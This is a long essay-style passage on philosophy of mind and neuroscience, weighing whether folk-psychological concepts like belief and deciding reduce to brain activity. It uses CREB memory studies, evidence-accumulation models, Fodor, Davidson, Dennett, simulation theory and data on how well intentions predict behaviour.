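In the extracts in *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, Kim writes that it "seems absurd" to count a mental and a physical state as independent, sufficient causes of the same event. Anyone who accepts that physical events have physical causes must then conclude that a mental state such as a wish either does nothing or is identical to the brain state. Reductionists accept the second option, which leaves only one cause.

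Critics mostly attack the comparison with the bullets. Either bullet could have arrived without the other, but on the view Kim attacks, the wish depends on the brain state, so the two may not compete as causes. The argument also seems to prove too much, because if a brain state deprives a distinct wish of its effects, the molecules in a neuron should deprive the neuron of its effects too. A reductionist can again avoid the problem by appealing to identity, replying that the neuron's firing just is a set of molecular events. The argument gives a reason to look for identities between mental states and brain states, but no evidence that neuroscientists will find any.

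### Memory and a molecule

Bickle thinks neuroscientists have already explained some mental capacities through the brain, and more directly than most philosophers expect. On this view, which he calls ruthless reductionism, experimenters intervene on a molecule or a cell and track what the animal does. If its behaviour changes in the right way, they have found a mechanism of the mental capacity itself. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) uses the example of memory consolidation, the process that turns a fresh memory into a lasting one.

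Researchers had known since the 1980s that animals given a drug that stops their cells from making proteins can learn normally but don't form long-term memories. This drew attention to CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on and so start the production of other proteins. Roussoudan Bourtchouladze and colleagues found that mice lacking two forms of CREB did normally on memory tasks soon after training but poorly on long-term versions of the same tasks. Ted Abel and colleagues then blocked an earlier step in one of the chemical chains that activate CREB, mainly in the forebrain, and found a similar pattern on a task that depends on the hippocampus.

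Later experiments targeted individual memories. Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to raise levels of the protein CREB in about 15% of the neurons in part of the mouse amygdala, a region involved in fear, and taught the mice that a tone meant a shock. When the mice recalled the link, the treated neurons were three to four times as likely as untreated ones to have been active. In another experiment, Jin-Hee Han and colleagues killed the treated neurons after training, and the mice permanently lost their fear of the tone. Killing a similar number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

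Han's result counts against Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network argument, at least for simple memories, because a mouse's fear of a tone depended on a small set of particular cells. But Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator is much more complex and may be stored quite differently.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Carl Craver accept the experiments but not Bickle's interpretation of them. On their view, molecules explain how neurons change, neurons explain how circuits work, and circuits explain what the animal does. Bechtel compares ruthless reductionism to the old habit of crediting a trait to one gene while ignoring the other genes and environmental conditions it also needed. Bickle answers that the experimenters described CREB as a component of memory, with no steps between the molecule and memory. He grants that neurons and circuits exist but denies that an explanation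 of these results needs to mention them.

Scientists' papers seem to be weak evidence on this point, since people leave out steps they take for granted. The gap also shows up in prediction. An experimenter who knows that a mouse lacks CREB can predict that it will have forgotten its training by next week. But to predict what a normal mouse will fear, she has to know which sound came with the shock or read that from the pattern of its neurons, which requires analysis at a higher level than molecules.

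### Deciding as adding up evidence

"Deciding" is probably the best example of a mental term that neuroscientists have begun to reduce. Joshua Gold, Michael Shadlen and their colleagues showed monkeys a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots drifted together, left or right, while the rest flickered at random. The monkeys reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters made the task harder by reducing the share of dots that moved together.

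They explain the monkeys' choices with an accumulator model. At each moment the visual system supplies a noisy scrap of evidence, positive if it favours right and negative if it favours left. The brain adds up the scraps until the total reaches +B, when the monkey looks right, or −B, when it looks left. If the dots really are drifting right, the evidence per millisecond has an average of kc and a variance of 1, where c is the share of dots moving together and k measures the monkey's sensitivity. The probability p of a correct choice and the average response time t are then

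$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2kcB}}, \qquad t = \frac{B}{kc}\tanh(kcB) + t_0$$

where t₀ is the time the monkey needs to see the dots and move its eyes. The second formula follows from the first. The total ends at +B with probability p and at −B otherwise, so on average it ends at B(2p − 1), which equals B tanh(kcB). Since it grows by kc per millisecond, dividing by kc gives the time.

Several platitudes about deciding follow from these formulas. Close calls take longer, because t rises as c shrinks. Hasty people make more mistakes, because a lower threshold B reduces both t and p. If kcB = 1, the monkey is right 88% of the time. Doubling the threshold raises that to 98%, but the decision takes about two and a half times as long. Because the evidence is noisy, the same monkey facing the same dots will sometimes choose differently. Deriving the platitudes this way is close to what Nagel wanted from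 a reduction, with the bridge principle that deciding is accumulating evidence to a threshold.

The researchers also tested the model by fitting k, B and t₀ to the monkeys' response times alone. With nothing left to adjust, the formula for p came close to the monkeys' actual accuracy. Recordings from 54 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, towards the back of the brain, matched the model too. Before a monkey chose the target that a neuron responded to, the neuron's average firing rate rose, and it rose faster when the motion was stronger. The rate reached about the same level roughly a tenth of a second before the eyes moved, whether the decision had been quick or slow.

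In another experiment the researchers interrupted the monkeys by stimulating a brain area that controls eye movements, which made their eyes jump. The jump bent slightly towards the target the monkey was going to choose. It bent more when the monkey had seen stronger motion for longer, so the half-formed decision was already present in the circuits that prepare the movement. But when the monkey had to answer by looking at a target of a certain colour, and did not yet know where that target would appear, the bend did not reflect the decision. Monkeys can therefore form a decision before they know which movement will express it, which counts against the view, defended by James, that deciding is not a separate step from acting.

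### Free choices and forced ones

Monkeys judging dots are looking for a correct answer, whereas people choosing what to eat or wear usually aren't. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether free choices build up in the same way. Its 49 adult volunteers collected coloured balloons. On free trials they chose between two colours, and on forced trials they had to take the only colour shown. In both cases they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, then reported the colour. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86 seconds.

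The researchers followed three EEG signals. A signal that tracks accumulating evidence should climb more steeply before quick decisions than before slow ones, but reach about the same level just before the key press. The centro-parietal positivity, a voltage that builds up over the back of the head, showed this pattern in both free and forced choices.

The second signal was a weakening of the 8–30 Hz rhythms over the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. It also reached a common level in both kinds of choice, but the evidence about its slope is less consistent than Fong and colleagues' summary suggests. For free choices in the planned time window, they report a p-value below 0.001 with a t statistic of 1.47, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.14. A search across all time points found steeper slopes before faster decisions, but for free choices only in a stretch of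 about a tenth of a second.

The readiness potential over the left motor cortex, by contrast, rose to a fairly stable level before the key press, but its slope was not reliably related to the speed of the decision. Fong and colleagues suggest that it reflects a late gate that releases the movement, although other researchers model the readiness potential as an accumulator too. Fong and colleagues also caution that every participant used one hand, and that a signal involved in choosing between hands might have behaved differently.

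None of the three signals differed reliably between free and forced choices in the last moments before the key press, but this does not show that they were the same. There is also an alternative to the accumulator model, in which the brain does not add up evidence but responds to the first piece strong enough to cross a threshold, producing a brief signal at that moment. Because the moment varies from trial to trial, the average over many trials can look like a gradual climb. A model of this kind has matched both people's behaviour and the build-up of the centro-parietal signal about as well as an accumulator.

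The larger gap for predicting action is that Fong and colleagues studied when a decision would come and how fast it formed, not which colour a person would pick. The researchers write in Scientific American's *New study shows how the brain weighs evidence to make decisions* that the evidence comes from a person's own preferences, goals and experiences, so two people can go through the same process and make the same choice for different reasons. Neuroscience may therefore reduce deciding to brain activity quite well without reducing the preferences and goals that feed it.

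### Where the decision is

Gold and Shadlen's early work encouraged the view that sensory areas pass evidence to a decision area, which instructs the motor areas. Chandrasekaran and colleagues favour a newer view, in which the areas feed back to one another. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, recorded from across the brains of mice trained to report changes in an ambiguous picture, and found small groups of neurons integrating evidence in most brain areas.

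Cisek and Kalaska go further and drop the idea that the brain decides first and plans afterwards. They propose that it prepares several possible movements at once, and that these compete while evidence, expected payoff and other influences favour one or another. They point to cells in the area that Gold and Shadlen stimulated. When a monkey searches a display, these cells first respond to every conspicuous object, including the distracting ones, and later only to the one the monkey will look at.

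A decision can be reduced to brain activity even if it has no single location in the brain. On Lewis's account, a mental state is whatever fills a certain role, and a pattern spread over many thousands of cells can fill a role. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) describes neurons that fire in very different ways during a decision, yet all reflect one underlying quantity that predicts the monkey's choice. So and Shadlen (2022), in *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, found that when a monkey moves its eyes during a decision, individual neurons stop representing the decision, but the group maintains it by passing the information to neurons that are about to become active.

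Folk psychology is less accurate in assuming that deciding ends before acting begins. Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, recorded from several regions of the monkey brain, and their results fit models in which deciding and acting are two modes of a single system. This puts "deciding" somewhere in the middle of Hooker's scale, because a real process gathers evidence and ends in a commitment, but it is less distinct from action than people suppose.

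### Octopus pain and broken microchips

The most influential objection to reduction is that the same kind of mental state may have different physical bases. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that a great variety of animals seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents the argument that if quite different physical states can realise the same mental kind, that kind is not identical to any one of them. A mental state might also have different physical bases at different times within a single brain.

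Lewis and Kim replied by limiting the identities to particular species. Pain in general may not be any one neural state, but human pain could be one, lizard pain another and octopus pain a third. Bickle's example suggests that mechanisms may vary less across species than Putnam assumed, at least at the molecular level. Interfering with CREB-like proteins in sea slug neurons blocks long-term but not short-term strengthening of connections, much as in mice.

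Local identities have a drawback for prediction. If the belief that it will rain takes a different form in each person's brain, a decoder trained on one person will not work on another, and if that form changes over the years, the decoder will eventually fail even for the person it was trained on. Reduction might still be true of each person, but neuroscience would be less general than folk psychology.

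Another objection concerns neuroscience's methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience techniques to a computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running video games such as *Donkey Kong* and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one of the games. These transistors performed a basic function that the game happened to need, but a careless researcher might have concluded that they were specialised for that game. The analyses found plenty of structure in the data but revealed very little about how the chip processes information, and Jonas and Kording doubted that more data would help.

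This is a serious worry about experiments that knock out a gene and observe what the animal forgets. But it is a poor argument against reductionism itself. Engineers can explain everything the chip does by its transistors and their connections, because they also know what the chip is for.

In a related complaint about neuroscience, John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for its neural causes, since an intervention may show that some neurons are necessary for the behaviour without showing what they contribute. A reductionist can accept this argument, which the history of the accumulator supports. Statisticians and psychologists had worked out models of evidence adding up to a threshold decades before Gold and Shadlen recorded anything resembling one, and without the models nobody would have known what a ramp in firing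 rates meant.

### Should neuroscientists revise the list of mental functions?

Neuroscientists took most of their categories, such as attention, memory and decision, from psychology, which took many of them from everyday speech. If the categories are wrong, searching for their neural counterparts may be a waste of time. Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that researchers cannot safely infer a mental process from activity in a brain region, because most regions are active in many kinds of task. He later helped build the Cognitive Atlas, a database of mental functions and the tasks meant to measure them, partly so that researchers could check the categories against evidence. Michael Anderson expects a more drastic revision. He argues that the brain reuses the same regions for many purposes, and that researchers should describe a region by the whole range of tasks it contributes to instead of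 a single function.

The posterior parietal cortex, which includes the area Gold and Shadlen recorded from, is a good example. According to Cisek and Kalaska, its cells reflect where objects are, what the animal is attending to, which movement it intends and how much reward it expects. They conclude that the region doesn't fit neatly into perception, cognition or action.

Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Craver argued in 2022 that brain data alone cannot settle the list of mental functions. Researchers often decide whether two tasks use the same mental function by checking whether they use the same neural mechanism. But any two mechanisms differ in some details, and deciding which details matter requires some idea of the mechanism's function. Francken and colleagues expect researchers to go round this circle repeatedly, correcting their accounts of both function and mechanism a little each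 time, which is roughly what the history of memory research suggests.

Fong and colleagues' balloon study raises this problem on a small scale. We ordinarily distinguish choosing from taking the only option, and the EEG signals give little reason to. Yet fMRI studies consistently find that free choices engage areas near the midline of the frontal lobes. Whether free and forced choices count as one function depends on whether a researcher is studying how a decision builds up or where its evidence comes from. A court still needs the distinction to decide whether a defendant had any alternative, however similar the EEG signals look.

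## The case that folk psychology will survive a finished neuroscience

Reductionists think neuroscientists will eventually find beliefs in the brain, so they expect talk of beliefs to survive. Other philosophers think it would survive even if neuroscientists finished their work and found nothing that matched it. Some of their arguments rely on how well folk psychology predicts people, while others would hold even if it predicted them badly.

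### A stranger at the airport

In the 1980s, Jerry Fodor's main evidence for folk psychology was its everyday success, which people hardly notice. In his example, a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and asks him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight, and days later the stranger meets him as he gets off the plane. If he doesn't turn up, the most likely reason is trouble with the airline. Mechanics is no help in predicting where his body will be next Thursday, but asking him works very well. Fodor gives no figures for how often such predictions are right.

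*What Was I Thinking?* (De Brigard, 2007) describes Fodor's argument that folk psychology is a successful theory, and that successful theories are true because otherwise their continued success would be luck. Fodor concludes that folk psychology is true and that the beliefs and desires it mentions are real.

Fodor also thinks folk psychology goes deeper than folk wisdom about the weather. "Red sky at night" connects one thing people can see with another, whereas folk psychology involves chains of reasoning about things they can't see. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia finds that Lysander has vanished in the night and concludes that his rival Demetrius has killed him. Lysander loves her, so he would not have left her willingly. Demetrius wants him out of the way, and people tend to try to get what they want. She is wrong, because a fairy has interfered, but the audience can follow her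 reasoning.

Fodor points out that geology's generalizations also have exceptions that nobody can list. A meandering river wears away its outer bank, unless it freezes or somebody builds a concrete wall there, and "concrete wall" is not a term in geology. Similarly, a man may leave his umbrella behind because he has had a stroke, an exception that a neurologist would have to explain. But folk psychology can explain some of its own failures. In De Brigard's example, a friend says he will come to a meeting at three but doesn't appear because he forgot.

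Eliminativists reply that a successful theory can be false. For centuries, Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets using a model that put the Earth at the centre. Churchland also suspects that people apply folk psychology where it works and bend their interpretations to fit. De Brigard thinks Churchland's case against folk psychology fails, but he still denies that folk psychology's success shows it is true. He thinks mental terms connect things people can observe, such as what a friend says today and where he is tomorrow, and can do so without naming anything in the friend's head.

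I think the Ptolemy example limits Fodor's argument without refuting it. Ptolemy's false theory worked because the planets do move regularly as seen from Earth. Folk psychology's success likewise shows that something in people is regular enough to track, but not that it has the properties of a belief.

### Money and phlogiston

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives another argument, on which folk psychology could be true and still have no counterpart in neuroscience. He uses Gresham's law from economics, the rule that bad money drives out good. If two kinds of coin have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. The law covers every kind of monetary exchange, including ones that use strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event that a physicist could describe. But a physical description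 of all of them would be a long list of unrelated things joined by "or", and it would not appear in any law of physics.

Fodor accepts token physicalism, the claim that every event is a physical event. But he denies that every kind of event in psychology or economics must match a kind in a more basic science. Each case of someone expecting rain could be a brain event even if those brain events had nothing in common that would interest a neuroscientist. He says his reasons are not conclusive, since the world could turn out otherwise.

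The same difficulty affects descriptions of what people do. A burnt child avoids the fire, but which movements count as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are. Similarly, no acoustic property belongs to every utterance of a word and to nothing else. In the 1980s Fodor thought this was why nobody could build a typewriter that took dictation. Phones now take dictation, but their programs were trained largely on recordings that people had transcribed, so they rely on the human practice of sorting sounds into words.

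Churchland uses his story about the alchemist who redefines his spirits as functional states to object to arguments like this one. He adds that the same move would also rescue phlogiston and the four humours of medieval medicine. A defender of phlogiston could call being "highly phlogisticated" an abstract state, point out that wood, coal and sulphur can all be in it, and conclude that no chemistry of any one of them could replace it.

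Fodor can answer that Gresham's law is true and useful, whereas chemists who understand oxidation gain nothing by adding phlogiston. But that answer works only if folk psychology's rules are true and useful too. So his argument about kinds and laws still depends on how well folk psychology has predicted and explained what people do.

### Davidson: no strict laws of the mind

Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events*, a paper from 1970, doesn't rely on that record. He starts from three principles that seem to contradict one another:

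1. At least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them.
2. Where one event causes another, some strict law covers the two, meaning a law with no "all else being equal" clause.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

If a man's decision moves his arm, the first two principles seem to require a strict law that the third rules out. Davidson answers that one event causes another however people describe them, but a law applies to events only under a particular description. The man's decision is also a physical event in his brain, and it falls under a strict law when described in some physical way, but not when described as a decision. Davidson calls this view anomalous monism, "monism" because mental events are physical events and "anomalous" because no strict laws govern them as mental.

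The third principle needs the most defence, and Davidson argues for it by comparing belief with length. Someone who measured three rods and found that A was longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A would suspect the ruler, or think that a rod had bent, because nothing counts as a length unless lengths can be put in order. Davidson thinks that, similarly, a person's beliefs, desires and actions must mostly make sense together for the person to have any beliefs, even mistaken ones.

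An observer therefore cannot assign beliefs one at a time. If a man answers "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, his answer shows he believes it only if he understood the question and meant to answer it, and each condition an observer adds refers to another mental state. Neuroscientists might find the same brain state, B, in thousands of people who expect rain, and then meet a man in state B who hangs out his washing, leaves his umbrella at home and tells everyone it will be fine. If they deny that he expects rain, their law linking B to that belief has an exception. If they rely on the scan and insist that he does expect rain, then on Davidson's view they are no longer talking about belief.

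Davidson concludes that someone could know the whole physical history of the world and still be unable to predict a single mental event, described as a mental event. They might know every movement a man's arm will make without knowing that he will be bidding at an auction.

Davidson's argument leaves room for a decoder that is right 99% of the time, because he accepts rough generalisations. In his view, if one sort of mental event has usually gone with one sort of physical event, that is often good reason to expect the same again in about the same proportion. The program that Haynes and colleagues used to read intentions needs nothing stricter.

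In reply to the appeal to rationality, Churchland argues that folk psychology's reliance on logical relations between propositions doesn't make it normative, since the gas laws rely on arithmetical relations between numbers and don't prescribe how gases ought to behave. Some of the rules people use also have nothing to do with good reasoning, such as the rule that someone who wants something with all their heart will be shattered to learn that they can't have it. He also expects a better science to improve people's idea of good thinking, which may turn out not to be about sentences.

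His alchemy objection also applies here. An alchemist could have said that talk of spirits has its own standards, so we should expect no laws linking spirits to atoms. Eliminativists agree with Davidson that beliefs won't reduce to neuroscience, but they see this as a reason to drop beliefs.

But the comparison seems weaker here. Chemists who gave up the spirits could go on arguing with one another about metals. It is much harder to see how someone could give up attributing beliefs and still treat other people's noises as claims to argue with. Davidson says that if we can't find a coherent pattern in what others think and do, we give up the chance to treat them as persons. This is a good reason to expect people to go on attributing beliefs, but a weaker reason to think that beliefs exist, since people may be unable to do without a useful fiction.

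### Dennett's Martian

In 1981 Daniel Dennett imagined Martians far cleverer than us who can predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of them as having beliefs. One of them competes with a human to predict what people will do. They hear a woman on the phone say that her husband is coming home early with his boss, and that he should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, down to how the car will slow at each junction. The human's success with so little information looks like magic to it.

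Suppose the Martian watches a stockbroker order 500 shares. It can predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the phone and every vibration of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Unless the Martian sees that all those movements are ways of ordering the shares, Dennett thinks it has overlooked a real pattern in the world.

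The intentional stance is Dennett's name for treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett uses an idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to explain when the patterns this stance picks out are real. A series is random if nothing shorter than a complete copy will reproduce it. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete copy, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

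Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots, ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars. Copying it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars takes far fewer, even if the printer has made some mistakes. If nine dots are wrong, ten bits are enough to locate each one, and the list of mistakes adds only 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong at random, the cheapest way of listing the mistakes takes about

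$$900 \times \left(-0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75\right) \approx 730$$

bits, so the bars still save something. If half the dots are wrong, the list alone takes about 900 bits and the bars save nothing.

The saving in the middle case is 0.19 bit per dot, which is also how much information a predictor who is right 75% of the time gives about a choice between two equally likely options. So Dennett's test is close to a test of whether predictions based on the pattern would beat chance, over enough data to save more bits than it takes to state the pattern. He illustrates this with two gamblers. Jones bets on a simple pattern and puts up with many errors, while Brown finds a complicated one with fewer. Dennett counts both patterns as real if both gamblers get rich.

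He then applies this to a world whose physics is completely known. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three comes on or stays on, and any other goes off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every square without error. But some shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid, and people can predict where a glider will go without calculating the squares. One could even build a chess-playing computer out of such shapes, using something like ten trillion squares. Someone who recognises it as a chess player can make a good guess at its next move by looking for the best one, with a tiny fraction of the effort of calculating the squares.

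The most direct reply to the idea that a finished neuroscience would make beliefs redundant is that the pattern in a chess player's behavior would still exist even if neuroscience could predict every move. It is easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but hopeless to do so by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from nerve to nerve. The pattern also need not match any structure in the head, just as the shape of a bird's wing follows aerodynamic principles that are not represented anywhere in the bird.

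Eliminativists can object that Dennett sets too low a standard for what counts as real. Ptolemy's circles also compressed a great deal of data about the planets. A brain decoder with 60% accuracy picks out a real pattern by Dennett's test, so passing it gives beliefs no special standing. Churchland could add that he never denied the pattern in behaviour, only that states with the properties of beliefs produce it, and Dennett partly agrees with him on this.

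Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test of whether a pattern is real. A pattern does well on this test if a short program can faithfully interpret a physical system as having it. For beliefs, the result would depend on facts about brains and bodies as well as on successful predictions, and nobody yet knows how well beliefs would do.

Dennett's argument depends on prediction more than any other in this section. If people who reasoned about beliefs predicted actions no better than chance, there would be no pattern to defend. But folk psychology can survive without predicting better than neuroscience, as long as it takes much less work.

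### Predicting others with one's own mind

Simulation theorists think the neighbour who predicts that a man will take his umbrella is doing something simpler than applying a rule or looking for a pattern. She imagines being in his place, lets her own mind work out what to do, and predicts that he will do it. Her decision-making, which would normally lead her to act, instead produces a prediction about him. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed versions of this idea in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon developed another.

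Goldman thinks this explains why people often predict one another's mistakes. After a run of heads, many people feel that a fair coin is due to come up tails. A predictor who assumed that others were rational would get these people wrong, which Goldman says is what Davidson and Dennett should expect. But someone who makes the same mistake will predict them correctly without knowing that it is a mistake. Goldman also cites evidence that autistic children who have trouble understanding other people tend to do little pretend play, which may rely on the same ability.

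In Goldman's version, the neighbour still has to decide what the man believes and wants before she can run the simulation. Gordon thinks she doesn't need the concept of belief, because she can imagine the street from where the man stands and ask herself whether it is going to rain.

Stich and Shaun Nichols replied with an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Office workers who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been given a ticket wanted $1.96. People who hear about this result are usually surprised. If people predicted others by running their own decision-making, they should have expected the difference, since they would presumably behave the same way. Simulationists answer that imagining having chosen a ticket is not enough like choosing one, so the simulation starts from the wrong input.

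Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, argue that eliminativism follows from a false premise, that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Simulation theorists hold that people understand one another just by imagining themselves in the other person's position. If they are right, there may be no theory for neuroscientists to refute. Churchland answers that simulation depends on a theory, because a person needs to understand her own psychology to use it as a model. Eliminativists also don't need folk psychology to be a theory, as the example of cherubs showed.

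Gordon's version of simulation theory could even help eliminativists, who have to explain why people predict their neighbours so well if beliefs don't exist. They could answer that similar brains in similar situations would produce similar behaviour whatever was inside them. Simulation theory describes how people make predictions, whether they predict well or badly. By itself it can't show that beliefs are real.

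### Keeping one's word

Fodor arrived in Arizona partly because he had said he would. Saying so gave him a reason to go, and his host could have complained if he had stayed home without an excuse. Victoria McGeer thinks that commitments like this are central to folk psychology and that philosophers have paid too much attention to how observers predict behavior. Children learn what a person who says "I'll be there" or "I believe you" is expected to do next, and adults correct them when they don't do it. Adults hold themselves and each other to the same expectations. People become easier to predict because they work at making themselves understandable to others.

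For comparison, someone watching a chess game can predict with near certainty that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour. She can do this because the players know and follow the rule, and each would object if the other broke it, not because she has discovered a law about bishops.

Tadeusz Zawidzki calls the process mindshaping, which includes imitation, teaching and punishing people who break norms. He argues that mind-reading would hardly work without it. Almost any behaviour is compatible with indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires. A man who leaves his umbrella behind may expect sunshine, enjoy getting wet, or think it belongs to his brother. A neighbour can settle on one explanation quickly because the two of them grew up learning to want and conclude similar things in similar situations.

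Kristin Andrews questions how much people use beliefs to predict each other's actions. Customers expect a waiter to bring the menu because that is what waiters do, and a woman expects her brother to be late because he always is. On her account, people often turn to beliefs and desires afterwards, to explain or justify surprising behavior.

If these philosophers are right, better neural prediction would compete with only one of folk psychology's functions, and perhaps not the most important. A scan showing that a man will probably miss an appointment does not release him from his promise to come. The scan also could not replace the promise, which gives his friend a reason to hold him accountable.

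Dennett instead puts prediction first. He grants that folk psychology also helps people empathise and organise their memories, but says that without its predictive power "we would be baffling ciphers to each other". The two views can be combined, because norms would explain why the pattern Dennett describes exists, and people could hardly hold one another to promises if they could never foresee what anyone would do.

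A stronger eliminativist reply is that a practice can regulate behaviour very well even if the things it refers to don't exist. An oath sworn before a god may keep a witness honest whether or not the god exists. The regulative view therefore gives a good reason to expect people to go on talking about beliefs and intentions, but it doesn't show that those states exist.

The difference between the practice of folk psychology and the beliefs and desires it refers to would matter if neuroscientists built a machine that predicted ordinary conduct better than a neighbour can. If the machine used nothing like beliefs, Fodor would lose much of his evidence that they are real. Dennett could still call them a real pattern as long as using them remained the easier way to predict conduct, and Davidson's argument would not be affected. People would also still make promises, because Fodor's host in Arizona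 needs to know that he has agreed to come, not only that he is likely to.

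## How well people and behavioural models predict action without brain data

Psychologists have measured how well people's stated intentions predict what they do. In a typical study, people state how strongly they intend to exercise, take a medicine or use a condom, and researchers later record what they did. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier statistical summaries of such work, covering 422 studies and, according to Prestwich (2015), 82,107 participants. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives the average correlation between intention and later behaviour as 0.53, so intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared).

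This can be put on roughly the same scale as a decoder's accuracy. Suppose intentions and behaviour both follow bell curves, and someone predicts that every person with a stronger intention than the median will also act more than the median. With a correlation of r, the prediction is right with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of r = 0.53 corresponds to about 68%, close to the 71% of Haynes and colleagues' intention-reading program. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a questionnaire costs almost nothing and predicts whether people will carry out an intention.

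The link is weaker for exercise alone. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* combines 109 studies of 47,548 people and reports a correlation of 0.41, or about 63% on the same scale. But researchers study exercise because so many people fail at it. They have little reason to study whether people who have bought a train ticket then board the train. If nearly everyone did, the correlation could be weak even though the forecast was almost always right. So 28% is a poor measure of how well folk psychology predicts action overall, though a fair one for resolutions people find hard to keep.

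A correlation also doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour, since people who already run every morning both intend to run and do so. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intention by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

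If intentions drive behaviour as strongly as the correlation of 0.53 suggests, a rise of 0.66 in intentions should raise behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35, which is almost exactly what happened. So the shortfall, which psychologists usually cite as evidence of a gap between intending and doing, is what one would expect if the folk assumption that intentions bring about actions is right. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the two sets of studies cover different behaviours and a treatment can affect what people do other than by changing their intentions.

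### When intentions fail

Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who mean to act and don't. Sheeran and Webb describe many reasons for this. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People also put things off, or set a goal when calm and well fed and then face temptation when hungry. Some patients who strongly intended to go to a psychotherapy appointment stayed away because they were worried about it.

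Intentions predict action best when they are stable, meaning that people give the same answer when researchers ask them twice. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, found that stability also matters for exercise, as do commitment, a lack of competing goals and thinking of oneself as a person who exercises.

Nearly all of these explanations are themselves folk psychology. A neighbour who knows that a man is forgetful, or dreads his therapist, can correct her forecast without neuroscience. Habit is an exception. As people gain experience with an action, their intentions at first predict it better, then worse, because their surroundings start to trigger it automatically. An eliminativist could fairly cite habits as actions that beliefs and desires explain badly, but habits are easy to predict without any theory, from what the person did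 last time.

### Errors of everyday forecasting

People predict behaviour much less accurately when they have to imagine an unfamiliar situation. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The man was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. Milgram described the set-up to fourteen psychology students, who guessed on average that about 1% of people would continue to the maximum of 450 volts. A group of psychiatrists he asked expected about one person in a thousand to go that far. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers (65%) did.

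People can easily explain Milgram's result once they know it, for example by saying that the volunteers trusted the experimenter or were too embarrassed to refuse. But in his later versions of the experiment, the share who obeyed fully ranged from none to more than 90%, depending on details such as who gave the orders and whether other people refused. Folk psychology includes the right kinds of motive to explain this but gives little idea of how much each one matters.

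People also misjudge themselves. In a study published in 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, and 83% said they would do so themselves, but only 43% did. They overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and others by 13, presumably because they judged themselves by their good intentions and others by how people usually behave. When an act would make people look good, it may be more accurate to ask them what others will do.

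Simulation theorists think people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley tested whether deliberately doing this improves accuracy in 25 experiments, published in 2018. Volunteers tried to read emotions from faces, spot lies and fake smiles, or predict what their spouse would like to do. Those told to take the other person's perspective were no more accurate overall, and if anything slightly less, though they were sometimes more confident. The comparison group may have been simulating without being told to, so this doesn't refute simulation theory, but it suggests that trying harder to simulate helps little. In the last experiment, volunteers who could first talk to the other person became more accurate.

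Experts have a mixed record of predicting behaviour. In 2018 Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published 208 academics' forecasts of an experiment in which about 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, motivated by different payments or messages. The academics' average forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77 across the incentives and were more accurate than those of 96% of the individual academics. Online workers' forecasts ranked the incentives about as well as the academics' did.

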